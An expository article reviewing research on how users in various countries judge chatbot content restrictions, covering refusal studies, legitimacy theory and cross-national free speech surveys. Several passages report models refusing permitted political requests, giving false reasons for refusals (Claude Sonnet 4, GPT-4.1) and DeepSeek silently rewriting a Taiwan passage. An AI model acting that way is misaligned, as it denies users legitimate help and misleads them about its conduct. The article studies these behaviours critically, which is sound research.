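# How Users in Different Political Systems Judge the Content Restrictions of AI Models

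## What makes a content restriction legitimate in a user's eyes?

Companies that build AI chatbots, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, limit what their models will write. A content restriction is any rule, training or filter that stops a model from producing certain content or steers it away from it. Some restrictions cover instructions for violence, while others touch politics, religion or medicine, where people disagree about what a chatbot should write and who should decide. A user may accept a restriction as legitimate, or reject it as arbitrary or paternalistic, or as censorship.

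For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, told ten models that there was a protest in a certain country and asked for a flyer criticizing its leader. It sent each request five times from an internet address in Australia. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the flyer every time when the target was Donald Trump or Charles III, but declined every time when the target was Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman or the king of Thailand.

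In a refusal, the model openly declines the request, as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick often did with "I can't help with that". In a deflection, it avoids the request without openly declining, for instance by producing a flyer that contains no criticism. Deflection went further when Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked DeepSeek's model to repeat a Wikipedia passage on Taiwan and received a different text describing Taiwan as an "inalienable part of China". *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a third category, partial compliance, into research on refusals. In partial compliance, the model gives general information but leaves out the specific, usable detail, without saying that anything is missing. For the flyer, this might be a page of design tips with nothing about the king.

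A separate filter can also block the exchange, so that the user gets an error message or nothing. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) reports such blocks in 2 percent of 3,200 exchanges and describes them as in some ways the barest refusal possible, since the message is not in the model's voice.

### Acceptance, justification and satisfaction

The Oversight Board judged the flyer refusals by international human rights law, under which laws that penalise criticism of a government are incompatible with freedom of expression. The Board was assessing normative legitimacy, meaning whether a rule is justified regardless of what people believe about it. It did not survey users and did not need to, since its argument does not depend on whether a Thai royalist approves of the refusals or an Australian is angered by them.

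The royalist and the Australian differ in perceived legitimacy, which is a person's belief that the rule-maker has the right to set a rule and that the rule deserves acceptance. Organisational researchers usually start from the definition in *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), which describes legitimacy as "a generalized perception or assumption" that what an entity does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values and beliefs of some socially constructed system. "Generalized" means that users judge a chatbot company over many actions, so a single silly refusal need not destroy its legitimacy. Because norms belong to a particular social system, users in Bangkok and Brisbane can judge an identical refusal differently without either of them misunderstanding it.

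Suchman also separated three grounds for the judgment: the audience's self-interest (pragmatic legitimacy), its approval of the conduct (moral legitimacy), and the conduct being comprehensible or taken for granted (cognitive legitimacy). The cognitive kind is easy to overlook. Someone who has never seen a newspaper criticise the king may not see the missing flyer as the result of anyone's decision.

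User satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a restriction is legitimate. Zheng and colleagues had 480 people in the United States rate chatbot answers while imagining either a harmless or a malicious motive for the question. Participants preferred full compliance in both cases. A person told to collect classic jokes to use against some group was happier to get the jokes, but that is weak evidence about whether a rule against supplying them would be improper. The researchers could not confirm that participants stayed in role, so the finding deserves some caution, but a user with a real malicious motive is unlikely to be less pleased with full compliance.

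A user can dislike a restriction and still consider it legitimate. A chemistry teacher who cannot get a synthesis route may be annoyed and still think the company is right to withhold it, since the model cannot check who is a teacher. The review article *Legitimacy as a social process* traces a similar distinction to Max Weber, by way of Dornbusch and Scott (1975). Propriety is a person's belief that a norm is desirable, and validity is the belief that one is obliged to obey it. A user can think a ban on election jokes is foolish and still feel obliged to obey it, which might mean dropping the request instead of rewording it until the model complies.

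### Fair procedure or the right answer?

The psychologist Tom Tyler has given the best-known explanation of why people accept decisions that go against them. In *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, Tyler (2006) described legitimacy as a property of an authority that leads people to defer to it voluntarily, out of obligation rather than fear of punishment or hope of reward. He argued that this obligation comes largely from procedural justice, people's sense of whether an authority decides fairly. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, he divided that sense into how fairly decisions are made, which includes voice (a chance to put one's case) and neutrality, and how fairly people are treated, which includes trust and respect.

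There is a lot of evidence, though it comes mostly from encounters with the law. Tyler's *Does the American Public Accept the Rule of Law?*, for example, examined why people defer to legal authorities. MacCoun's *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005) reviewed a literature that had grown enormously since the 1970s and repeatedly found that citizens care a great deal about how an outcome was reached. MacCoun also called procedural fairness a double-edged sword. In the case of AI companies, a polite explanation and an appeals form could win acceptance for a rule that nobody should accept.

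A simpler rival is the substantive model, in which people accept an authority when they think its decisions are right. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* (Tyler and Sevier, 2014) compares the two models for courts. On the substantive model, public support depends on whether people think courts establish the truth and punish justly, so a belief that wrongful verdicts are common should reduce support however courteous the judges are. The equivalent for chatbots is outcome agreement, or whether the user would have made the same decision.

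Both accounts can be true at once, and they are hard to distinguish in everyday life because people who like a decision tend to call the procedure fair. Their predictions differ only when a fair process produces an unwelcome decision or a dubious process produces a welcome one. Experiments on who decides therefore have to vary the decision as well as the decision-maker.

Chatbots also fit the procedural account awkwardly. A defendant sees a judge and hears arguments, while the person who asked for the flyer sees only one sentence. They can add context and try again, which gives them some voice, but they cannot tell whether the chatbot is neutral unless they request the same flyer against several leaders, and they do not know who wrote the rule. Because users see so little of the procedure, their agreement with the outcome may well matter more with chatbots than with courts. This is a conjecture,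 and it could be wrong if users judge fairness from small cues such as tone.

### Safety refusal or political censorship?

Users judge a refusal largely by what they think it is for. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes censorship from other refusals by motive. It defines a refusal as any case in which a model declines to answer, whether because of ethical concerns, safety guidelines or lack of knowledge. Censorship is the subset of refusals tied to the suppression of politically sensitive content, often under outside norms, regulation or pressure. The study covers only "hard" censorship, meaning explicit refusals. "Soft" censorship, such as selective framing or the rewriting of history, need not involve a refusal, and the DeepSeek text on Taiwan is a fair example.

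The motive behind a refusal isn't visible, so the researchers needed a way to infer it. They built 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half from tweets censored in five countries and half adapted from prompts sensitive in China. They then replaced each prompt with a bland question asking whether the model could answer questions about the topic. A model might refuse the original prompt because something in it is harmful, but they argued that only the topic could explain a refusal of the bland question, so they counted those refusals as censorship. GPT-4o completely refused 37 percent of the original prompts and 7 percent of the bland questions. The figures were 32.5 and 0.9 percent for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, and 26 and 12 percent for a DeepSeek R1 model.

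The idea is clever, but the measure is rough. A model can easily answer "yes" to the bland question, and a refusal may be a crude reaction to keywords that nobody designed for political ends. The highest censorship rate, 27 percent for the small Llama 3.1 model, is based on about an eighth of its answers, because the calculation excludes the other 87 percent as irrelevant or nonsensical. Yadav and colleagues also suggest in their introduction that a drop in refusals once the politics is removed is a sign of censorship, but that test would flag different models than their main measure does.

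If researchers with thousands of prompts and access to seven models struggle to separate the two, a person who has seen one refusal is unlikely to manage it. Suppose a model refuses to write the flyer against the Saudi crown prince, saying it could put people at risk. That risk is real in Riyadh, where a careful friend might give the same warning, but it is a strange thing to worry about in Brisbane. The refusal could come from a deliberate rule, a general caution about protests, or patterns in the training data. The Oversight Board could not determine which, even with the full set of answers.

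A model's own explanation does not settle whether a restriction is legitimate. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes declined on the grounds that it does not make protest material about any political leader, but it did make flyers against Trump and Charles III. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 cited mainly length when it declined to repeat the Wikipedia article on the persecution of Uyghurs, although their data included more than 380 cases in which it had repeated a longer article. Hardly any users make the comparisons they would need to see that such reasons are doubtful.

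Explanations for refusals also usually don't identify who made the rule. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. Of the refusals, 70 percent appealed to ethics or law, treating the request itself as wrong, 23 percent gave no reason, and only 6 percent cited the provider's rules. The proportions may differ for political requests, which are less plainly harmful. Still, users can seldom tell from a refusal whose rule is being applied, so they have to guess, and whether they see a chatbot's restriction as legitimate depends largely on whose rule they think it is.

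### How researchers measure the judgment

The simplest instrument is a rating scale. Zheng and colleagues had participants rate each answer immediately after reading it, using seven-point scales for ethical appropriateness, helpfulness, frustration, willingness to use the model again and several other reactions. Ratings isolate the effect of wording well, since a researcher can keep the question fixed and change only the answer. But none of these scales measured whether participants thought the company had any right to set the rule. A participant who gave a low rating might have considered the rule illegitimate or merely found the answer useless.

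Conjoint experiments test the features of the rule itself more directly. A respondent chooses between two imaginary chatbots after reading their descriptions. The first might refuse election questions under a rule that its maker wrote, without giving a reason; the second might refuse medical questions under a rule from parliament, and give a reason. A computer draws every feature at random, and the task repeats with fresh draws. Independent draws separate features that tend to occur together in real life, such as a state-made rule, a sensitive topic and a vague explanation. Chatbots that give reasons are therefore on average like those that don't in every other respect, and the researcher can compare how often people choose each. If respondents pick 56 percent of the chatbots that give a reason and 44 percent of those that don't, giving a reason raises the chance of being chosen by 12 percentage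 points, averaged over all the other features.

A conjoint experiment on its own shows how people rank restrictions but not the point at which they stop accepting them, because respondents must pick one of two chatbots even if they reject both. Averages can also hide disagreement. If half the respondents want the state involved and the other half oppose it just as strongly, the estimated effect is about zero. The choices are also hypothetical, so people may care about an appeals process when they see it listed in a table but not think about it afterwards.

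Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) provides data on real requests. People on the site type a question, read answers from two models and choose the better one. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) uses nearly 50,000 of these comparisons and separates refusals on ethical grounds from those on technical grounds. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses data from the same site to model which answers people choose and whether they make risky requests. Because these users want what they ask for, their choices are better evidence than role-play. But a refusal is bound to look bad next to a full answer, and the data don't record whether users found the rejected answer unhelpful or inappropriate.

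Actual switching would be the strongest evidence of how users judge restrictions, since leaving a service means giving something up, but it is also the scarcest. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 American users about how they choose among assistants, but it did not observe them switching. Even a complete record of who left which service would need careful interpretation, because people also switch for price and speed, and a user who stays may have no alternative, particularly where the state blocks foreign services.

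### From chatbots to social media to state censorship

Studies of chatbots are the most relevant to this question, but they are also the newest. Those by Zheng and colleagues, Pasch, and Kireyev and Vitorino measure satisfaction or preference more than legitimacy, and Zheng and colleagues recruited only in the United States. Studies of social media moderation are the next most relevant, because there too a private company writes rules for a large public and enforces them partly by machine. Research on state censorship is the least relevant, because a state can punish, its rules cover a person's whole information supply, and respondents may not feel safe answering honestly. But it deals directly with life under authoritarian rule, and a chatbot that follows Chinese law carries some of that state's authority.

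Findings about social media moderation may not apply to AI models. When a platform removes a post, it keeps an audience from reading something a person has already written in their own name. If a model declines to write a flyer, the user can still write it. Users may therefore accept more company control over what a model writes than over what they publish themselves. If so, studies of post removal would overstate how much users object to refusals.

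There are also reasons to expect the reverse. If users notice that a chatbot's answer has been trimmed for political reasons, they could resent it more than a deleted post. Since 2024, Meta has notified users when it removes content following a government request, and a platform can block a post in one country while leaving it up elsewhere. The refusals that the Oversight Board recorded reached a user in Australia, where the flyer is legal, and came with no reliable notice of their cause. Dai and colleagues add that a search engine offers a list of sources to choose from, while a chatbot gives a single answer, often without sources.

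## Which restrictions do people in different countries support?

People's support for a content restriction depends a good deal on its purpose. The most direct evidence on AI models comes from two surveys that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) describe in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence*. In March 2024, they asked 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States about four purposes for which a company might adjust its model's output. Respondents rated how important each purpose was to them when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

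Accuracy meant consistently giving reliable information. Safety meant having safeguards to stop the AI from producing or encouraging anything illegal, dangerous or harmful. Bias mitigation meant trying to reduce bias and treat groups fairly. Aspirational portrayals meant encouraging positive values and presenting an ideal view of society.

Bias mitigation and aspirational portrayals can look alike. Suppose a third of a country's surgeons are women, but an image model draws a woman only one time in ten. Raising the model's share to a third would be bias mitigation because it would match reality, while raising it to half would be an aspirational portrayal because it would show a gender balance the profession hasn't reached.

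Americans rated accuracy highest, with a mean of 6.02, followed by safety (5.65), bias mitigation (5.54) and aspirational portrayals (4.55). Germans rated safety slightly above accuracy (5.29 to 5.14), followed by bias mitigation (4.75) and aspirational portrayals (4.43). Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected support to fall as the purpose moved from preventing harm towards promoting a view of how the world should be, and it did. Low ratings are ambiguous, however, because someone who gives aspirational portrayals a 1 may object to them or may not care about them.

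### Who wants AI output adjusted?

The table shows mean ratings and coefficients from separate regressions for the two countries, with Germany before the slash and the United States after it. Each coefficient is the difference in rating, in points on the seven-point scale, between otherwise similar people who are one point apart on the predictor or, for party support, between supporters and non-supporters. Coefficients in parentheses do not differ significantly from zero.

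| Germany / United States | Accuracy | Safety | Bias mitigation | Aspirational portrayals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 5.14 / 6.02 | 5.29 / 5.65 | 4.75 / 5.54 | 4.43 / 4.55 |
| AI use | 0.18 / (−0.01) | 0.14 / (−0.03) | 0.26 / (0.03) | 0.29 / 0.15 |
| Support for free speech | 0.25 / 0.12 | 0.21 / (−0.01) | 0.14 / (0.02) | 0.12 / (−0.02) |
| Right-wing or conservative orientation | −0.12 / −0.05 | −0.10 / (−0.04) | −0.16 / −0.11 | −0.13 / (0.02) |
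| Green or Democratic supporter | 0.30 / (0.04) | 0.31 / (0.16) | 0.40 / (0.05) | 0.32 / 0.26 |

Experience with AI is related to support for restrictions mainly in Germany. A German who scores 6 out of 7 for AI use would rate bias mitigation about 1.3 points higher than a similar German who never uses AI. In the United States, AI use is related only to support for aspirational portrayals. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that users and non-users come to hold similar opinions once a technology is widespread. That may be right, but two countries are too few to test it, and the samples came from different survey companies with different quotas.

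Germans on the right care less about all four purposes than Germans on the left. In the United States, conservatives give lower ratings to accuracy and bias mitigation, but the difference on safety is not significant. Ideology predicts support for aspirational portrayals in Germany but not in the United States, where its coefficient is close to zero, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch write that it predicts American support. Party differences are also broader in Germany. Green supporters rate all four purposes higher than other Germans do, whereas Democrats stand out only on aspirational portrayals once the model accounts for ideology.

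Gender matters more than any of these in the American safety ratings, where women's ratings are 0.69 points higher than men's. Still, all the predictors together explain only 4 to 13 percent of the variation in ratings across the two countries, so a company can predict little about what someone wants from a model based on their country, politics, age and habits.

The most surprising result is that Germans who agreed more strongly that everyone should be able to express any idea in public, however controversial, also cared more about safety measures. In research on social media, by contrast, people who value free speech tend to resist moderation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not regard a model's output as human speech and so may not extend the same protection to it.

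Another possible explanation is that both sets of questions ask people to endorse things that sound good, and some respondents give high scores to everything. That habit would produce the German pattern, in which free speech support goes with higher ratings for all four purposes. In the United States, the link holds only for accuracy. The more cautious conclusion is that supporters of free speech are no more hostile to safety measures in AI than anyone else.

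The survey also didn't mention any drawbacks of safety measures. A respondent could give safety a 7 without considering that the same measures might block her own question about medication doses. The phrase "illegal, dangerous, or harmful" also covers both nerve agents and insults. High ratings for safety are therefore weak evidence about cases where people disagree over what counts as harm.

### Should AI be allowed to offend?

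The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, surveyed people in 33 countries in October 2024 through YouGov and partner firms. Its executive director, Jacob Mchangama, reported the main results on AI in *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, published by FIRE, an American free speech organisation. In every country, fewer than half of respondents supported AI generating content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Deepfakes of politicians, meaning realistic fake images or recordings, had the least support, at no more than 38 percent in any country. In the United States, support was 21.5 percent, according to *Survey*, an article in the magazine Reason.

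People seem to hold AI to a stricter standard than they hold each other. Reason reports that in the same survey, 80 percent of Trump voters and 74 percent of Harris voters would tolerate speech that offends their own religion. Yet in every country surveyed, including the United States, fewer than half of people supported AI producing such content. The comparison isn't exact, because it is easier to tolerate a statement than to support a machine that makes it. But the gap is at least 24 points, and differences in wording would need to have a very large effect to explain all of it.

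The low support for deepfakes may reflect opposition to deception rather than a wish to protect politicians from criticism. Among both Trump and Harris voters, 89 percent would allow criticism of the government. The survey doesn't show whether they would want a chatbot to write a flyer against the king of Thailand, and we can't infer much about that from their objection to deepfakes, because a flyer doesn't mislead anyone.

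India and Pakistan were among the countries most permissive towards AI-generated speech, and Japan and France among the least, according to NextShark's *Less young Americans support free speech, global survey finds*. Yet Pakistan ranks near the bottom of the 33 countries on support for free speech overall, so a country's tolerance of offensive speech evidently doesn't determine its tolerance of offensive AI output. Enthusiasm for AI might explain the difference, but in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's German data, the heaviest users of AI wanted more adjustment of its output.

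The survey also asked who should regulate AI-generated content. In every country except Taiwan, at least a plurality wanted governments and technology companies to do it together. Fifty-three percent of American respondents supported government regulation of AI-generated speech. For social media, larger shares favoured no regulation or regulation by the companies alone. Here too, respondents were more willing to restrict a model than a platform where people speak for themselves.

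Mchangama regards the results as a warning. He argues that the harm lies in how people use a tool, so the law should punish fraud and harassment and leave controversial topics alone. He calls the opposing approach "preemptive safetyism" because it blocks speech before anyone has produced it. His argument is about whether restrictions are legitimate, so a majority in a survey can't refute it. But for a company that wants to know what the public will accept, the survey counts against the more permissive position.

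Chatbots have nevertheless become more permissive. The think tank tested six major chatbots with 268 prompts on controversial but legal topics, such as transgender athletes in women's sport and the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. The chatbots refused more than 40 percent of the prompts in 2024 and about 25 percent a year later. The prompts and the survey covered different things, so the drop in refusals doesn't mean that companies are defying public opinion. For example, someone who doesn't want AI to generate insults to the flag may still want it to answer a question about transgender athletes.

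### One hateful post in ten countries

Surveys that ask about types of content leave respondents to imagine their own examples, so a French and an American respondent may disagree because they have different posts in mind. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in their social media study, *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, by showing everyone the same text. Their 13,475 respondents came from Australia, Brazil, France, Germany, Greece, Slovakia, South Africa, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.

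The post called its targets "filthy animals" and demanded that they be punished. The researchers adapted it from an example of a violation in the guidelines of X, formerly Twitter. Each respondent saw one randomly assigned version, in which the attacker targeted a person of a different ethnic group or skin colour, a different gender or a different sexual orientation. Respondents then chose whether a platform such as Facebook or X should leave the post alone, add a warning label, reduce its reach, remove it or suspend the account.

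About 72 percent chose removal or suspension, 21 percent chose a label or reduced reach, and 7 percent would have done nothing. Support for removal or suspension varied little by target. It was 74.2 percent for a person's ethnicity, 71.9 percent for sexual orientation and 69.2 percent for gender, and only the gap between ethnicity and gender was statistically significant.

Support for removal or suspension varied widely by country, from 56.1 percent in the United States to 82.1 percent in France, with Brazil just behind France. Of the American respondents, 14.4 percent would have left the post alone, compared with 3 to 4 percent in Brazil and South Africa. Americans were also unusually sensitive to the target. When the post attacked someone's ethnicity or sexual orientation, 60 percent wanted removal or suspension, but only 48 percent did when it attacked someone's gender.

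The same survey included more general questions, which the Technical University of Munich's *Global survey shows rejection of unrestricted freedom of expression* (2025) summarises. Across the ten countries, 79 percent of respondents wanted platforms to remove incitement to violence. The figure was 86 percent in Germany, Brazil and Slovakia and 63 percent in the United States. Only 17 percent thought users should be able to post offensive content to criticise particular groups, from 9 percent in Brazil to 29 percent in the United States. Respondents agreed much less about who should be mainly responsible for a safe environment, with 35 percent choosing platforms, 31 percent individual citizens and 30 percent governments.

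Within countries, people on the right were usually less likely to support removal or suspension. Theocharis and colleagues compared respondents at the 10th and 90th percentiles of the ideological scale. Where the difference was statistically significant, it ranged from 14 percentage points in France to 24 in the United Kingdom. It was not significant in South Africa or Slovakia.

Views on free speech were a more reliable predictor. Before seeing the post, respondents rated their priorities on a scale from 0 (free speech comes first) to 100 (protection from harm comes first). The gap between respondents at the 10th and 90th percentiles of this scale was 11 points in Slovakia, 25 in the United Kingdom and 30 in Sweden and the United States, and it was significant in every country. Much of ideology's effect also depended on these values. Left and right both strongly supported removal or suspension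 among people who put protection from harm first, but they differed more among committed supporters of free speech.

### National tradition or individual values?

A common explanation for why countries differ is their legal tradition. American law protects even very offensive speech from government restriction, and Sweden's constitution also gives speech unusually strong protection. Theocharis and colleagues class both countries as liberty-based. They class France, Germany, Brazil and South Africa as dignity-based, because the law there puts more weight on protecting people from degradation. Germany, for example, bans Holocaust denial and some personal insults even when they are unlikely to lead to violence.

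Respondents in the liberty-based countries were less supportive of removing the hateful post, as one would expect if tradition shapes opinion. The American and Swedish respondents stood apart from the others. Theocharis and colleagues nevertheless stress individual values, because those predict support under both kinds of law. They conclude that attitudes are "not as polarized or context-dependent as often assumed". When the university announced the survey a year earlier, Kosmidis put more weight on context, describing people's beliefs as strongly dependent on cultural norms, political experience and legal traditions.

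The two positions answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Values explain why French people disagree with each other about removing the post, while tradition might explain why average support is 26 points higher in France than in the United States. Finding that values matter everywhere doesn't explain that gap, just as the fact that tall parents have tall children in every country doesn't explain why the Dutch are taller than the Japanese.

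Nationality outweighs ideology in a rough comparison of French and American respondents, assuming that the ideological gap in each country is centered on the national average. A French respondent near the right-wing end would have about a 75 percent chance of supporting removal or suspension (the average of 82 minus half the gap of 14). An American near the left-wing end would have at most a 68 percent chance (the average of 56 plus half of 24, the largest ideological gap in any of the countries).

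Personal values come closer to offsetting the national difference. Support would reach about 71 percent among Americans who put protection from harm first, and might be as low as 67 percent among French respondents who put free speech first. Support doesn't change evenly with values, and in several countries it stops rising past the midpoint of the values scale. But personal values and nationality seem similarly important for this post.

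A better test would compare French and American respondents who gave the same answer on free speech and harm. If the difference between them disappeared, values would account for it. Even then, tradition could be the deeper cause, since people who grow up under a law against hate speech may learn to put harm first. The values question also nearly restates the outcome, because someone who has just said that harm matters more than free speech would be rather inconsistent to leave the post up.

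Ten countries are too few to isolate the effect of law. Only two are liberty-based, so it is hard to separate the effect of American law from everything else that is unusual about American politics. All ten are also democracies, so the study can't show whether values have the same effect where the government controls what people read.

*Free Expression Seen as Important Globally* (Poushter, Smerkovich and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 35 countries that asked how important it is that people can say what they want without government censorship. In Germany, 87 percent answered "very important", the highest share of any country, compared with 80 percent in Sweden, 75 percent in France and 62 percent in the United States. These results also count against a simple version of the legal explanation. If dignity-based law taught people to care less about free speech, Germany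 should be well below the United States. Such law may instead affect which limits people see as compatible with free speech, so that a German can consider free speech essential and still think it does not protect a post calling people animals.

Evidence on chatbots also points to large differences within countries. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between chatbot answers to everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel. In most sets, the answers differed in how traditional or secular their values were and in how much they emphasized survival or self-expression, two dimensions political scientists use to compare cultures. Preferences varied substantially from person to person in all five countries. The requests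 were mostly harmless, so the study doesn't measure support for restrictions. But it gives companies good reason to doubt that a single set of rules for each country would satisfy most people there.

### Free speech in principle and limits in practice

Almost everywhere, people value free speech and also support particular limits on it. In the Pew survey, a median of 59 percent considered free speech very important, and another 27 percent considered it somewhat important. The Future of Free Speech survey found majority support in all 33 of its countries, averaged across several issues. But *Who in The World Supports Free Speech* (Skaaning and Krishnarajan, 2025) describes this support as "lower and more divided" for statements that insult the flag or offend minorities or the respondent's own religion.

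Many Americans support free speech in principle but also support restrictions on specific kinds of speech. Good Authority's *What we learned about free speech in 2025* describes a survey in which 74 percent of American respondents called free speech a core value that should take priority. But when the researchers presented specific cases of threatening speech, respondents readily supported penalties up to account suspension. Brown (2025) cites Pew surveys in which 51 percent of Americans wanted the government to restrict false information online, even if this limited freedom of information, and 60 percent wanted technology companies to do so.

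These answers needn't be contradictory. People answering Pew's question about censorship probably think of a government silencing its critics, while people asked about a threat think of the victim. Most people can oppose both the censorship and the threat. The two views conflict when a rule intended for threats could also silence critics, a risk that concerns many Americans. In a FIRE poll from May 2025, 69 percent were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to suppress criticism of elected officials. In January 2026, 72 percent expressed a similar concern when FIRE asked about laws restricting AI-generated content.

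A large part of the public supports limits on AI-generated content and also worries about where those limits will lead. The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern, because FIRE campaigns against such laws and a question that mentions suppressing criticism invites concern. The main difficulty for developers is that a poll about free speech in general will make the public look more permissive than it is, while a poll about safety will make it look more restrictive. Only questions about particular requests are likely to show which ones people would restrict.

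Pew also found that in 31 of the 35 countries, more people considered free speech very important than thought they fully had it. In Turkey, the share who called press freedom very important rose from 45 percent in 2015 to 71 percent in 2024. Demand for free speech was low in Singapore, where only 35 percent considered it very important. This could make a restrictive chatbot more acceptable there, although Singaporeans were not asked about chatbots in either survey.

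### The public and the people who use AI

Nearly all these figures describe the general public. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's surveys, 26.8 percent of the Germans and 10.8 percent of the Americans never used AI at work or in their personal lives. These respondents had views on what a model should do, but a chatbot had never refused them a request. Their opinions matter to legislators, but a company that wants to keep its customers needs to know whether regular users think differently.

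The evidence is mixed on whether heavy users want less restriction. Theocharis and colleagues found that heavy social media users were less likely to want a hateful post removed or the poster's account suspended. If chatbots are similar, surveys of the public overstate how much restriction users will accept. In Germany, however, the people who used AI most gave the highest ratings to safety and bias mitigation, which suggests the opposite.

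Americans under 35 use AI especially often, and they have become less tolerant of controversial speech. NextShark reports that the share who would allow people to insult the American flag fell from 71 percent in 2021 to 43 percent in 2024. But the young people who use AI most may not be the ones who have become less tolerant, so these trends do not necessarily mean that heavy users want stricter chatbots.

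Surveying only users would not fully solve the problem, because people choose services partly for their rules. Theocharis and colleagues found that X users were less likely than others to support removal or suspension, and Facebook users were more likely. X may make people more permissive, or people who want more moderation may avoid it. Similarly, if a chatbot company surveys its own customers and finds high approval of its restrictions, this could mean that the rules are acceptable or that the people who objected have already gone elsewhere.

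## Does giving a reason make a refusal more acceptable?

Giving a reason makes a refusal somewhat more acceptable, but users care more about how much help they still get. An early study, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), compared four styles of refusal in two experiments, one on requests beyond a model's technical abilities and one on requests that its policies restrict.

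The baseline style was a brief denial without a reason, and the other three were factual, diverting and opinionated. Dai and colleagues describe similar styles as giving reasoning, pointing to an alternative and criticising the request. If someone asks a chatbot which party to vote for, a factual refusal might mention a rule against recommending parties, a diverting one might offer to compare the parties' tax plans, and an opinionated one might object that nobody should leave that choice to a chatbot.

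Participants found the baseline refusals more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style. But that style also offers the user some help, such as comparing tax plans, so its popularity doesn't show how much giving a reason helps on its own.

### What an explanation changes

Zheng and colleagues tested explanations and offers of help separately. Each of their 480 participants put two questions to each of four chatbots, which produced 3,840 ratings. The questions were neutral, such as "How do vaccines work?", but the instructions gave participants a harmless or malicious motive for asking. For the vaccine question, the harmless motive was completing a medical student's assignment, and the malicious one was writing a speech falsely claiming that vaccines are harmful.

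GPT-4o wrote five answers to every question in advance, without being given the motive. A direct refusal declined in a few words, and an explained refusal added a reason. A redirection declined but offered related information. Partial compliance gave general information and left out the specifics without saying so, while full compliance answered the question. Every participant saw each kind of refusal once and full compliance four times.

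The first row of the table gives the average ratings for full compliance on a seven-point scale. The other rows show how much each strategy raised or lowered ratings relative to those averages.

| | Frustration | Transparency | Ethical appropriateness | Future use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance (average rating) | 2.30 | 5.35 | 5.96 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | +1.11 | −0.94 | −0.62 | −1.21 |
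| Explained refusal | +2.31 | −1.10 | −1.45 | −2.19 |
| Redirection | +2.27 | −1.77 | −1.71 | −2.25 |
| Direct refusal | +2.85 | −2.63 | −2.36 | −2.98 |

An explained refusal did better than a direct one on all four measures, but by very different amounts. It closed 58 percent of the gap between a direct refusal and full compliance on transparency, 39 percent on ethical appropriateness, 27 percent on willingness to use the chatbot again and only 19 percent on frustration. So a reason seems to do more to make a refusal look appropriate than to make it less frustrating. This is encouraging for legitimacy because the appropriateness question measured how well the answer balanced being helpful with avoiding harm, which is closer to a judgment of the rule than frustration is.

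Redirection did no better than an explanation, which is odd because participants in Wester and colleagues' study liked diverting refusals. The alternatives offered here may have been less useful. One of the questions was how to make a fire without matches, and general camping advice would not help much with that.

Partial compliance did best of the four. Zheng and colleagues report that it reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with direct refusals. That reduction is in the frustration added relative to full compliance, which was 1.11 points for partial compliance and 2.85 for a direct refusal. Average frustration itself fell by about a third, from 5.15 to 3.41.

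### Does the user's motive matter?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the user's motive has a negligible effect. In their model of the ethical ratings, the response strategy explained 21.9 percent of the variation and the motive explained 0.04 percent. They recommend that developers concentrate on writing thoughtful refusals rather than detecting harmful intent.

However, participants gave about the same ratings overall whichever motive they had because motive raised the ratings of some answers and lowered those of others. Zheng and colleagues also fitted a model in which the effect of each strategy could depend on the motive. The estimates below are sums of that model's coefficients. They show how far each combination of strategy and motive fell below a full answer to a harmless request in ratings of ethical appropriateness.

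| | Harmless motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 0 | −0.31 |
| Partial compliance | −0.66 | −0.87 |
| Explained refusal | −1.92 | −1.28 |
| Redirection | −2.02 | −1.72 |
| Direct refusal | −3.05 | −1.97 |

When their assigned motive was malicious, participants considered a direct refusal about one point more appropriate, and full and partial compliance slightly less appropriate. One would expect this from people who think some requests deserve a refusal and others don't.

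The paper draws the opposite conclusion from these coefficients, that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals, but it bases this on the interaction terms alone. The model's separate penalty for mismatches (refusals of harmless requests and full answers to malicious ones) must also be included. With that penalty added, open refusals of harmless requests score worse than open refusals of malicious ones on both appropriateness and frustration.

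Explanations also helped more when the motive was harmless. An explained refusal scored 1.13 points higher than a direct one when the motive was harmless, and 0.69 points higher when it was malicious. People with innocent questions may need an explanation more because their purpose doesn't explain the refusal.

Zheng and colleagues found that the best predictor of most ratings was how closely an answer matched participants' expectations about what the chatbot should share. The effect size was 0.733 for satisfaction and 0.368 for ethical appropriateness. This measure resembles outcome agreement, so the result is consistent with users judging a refusal mainly by whether they would have made the same decision. But participants gave all the ratings together, and someone annoyed by an answer may rate it low on every scale.

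### Approval is no measure of safety

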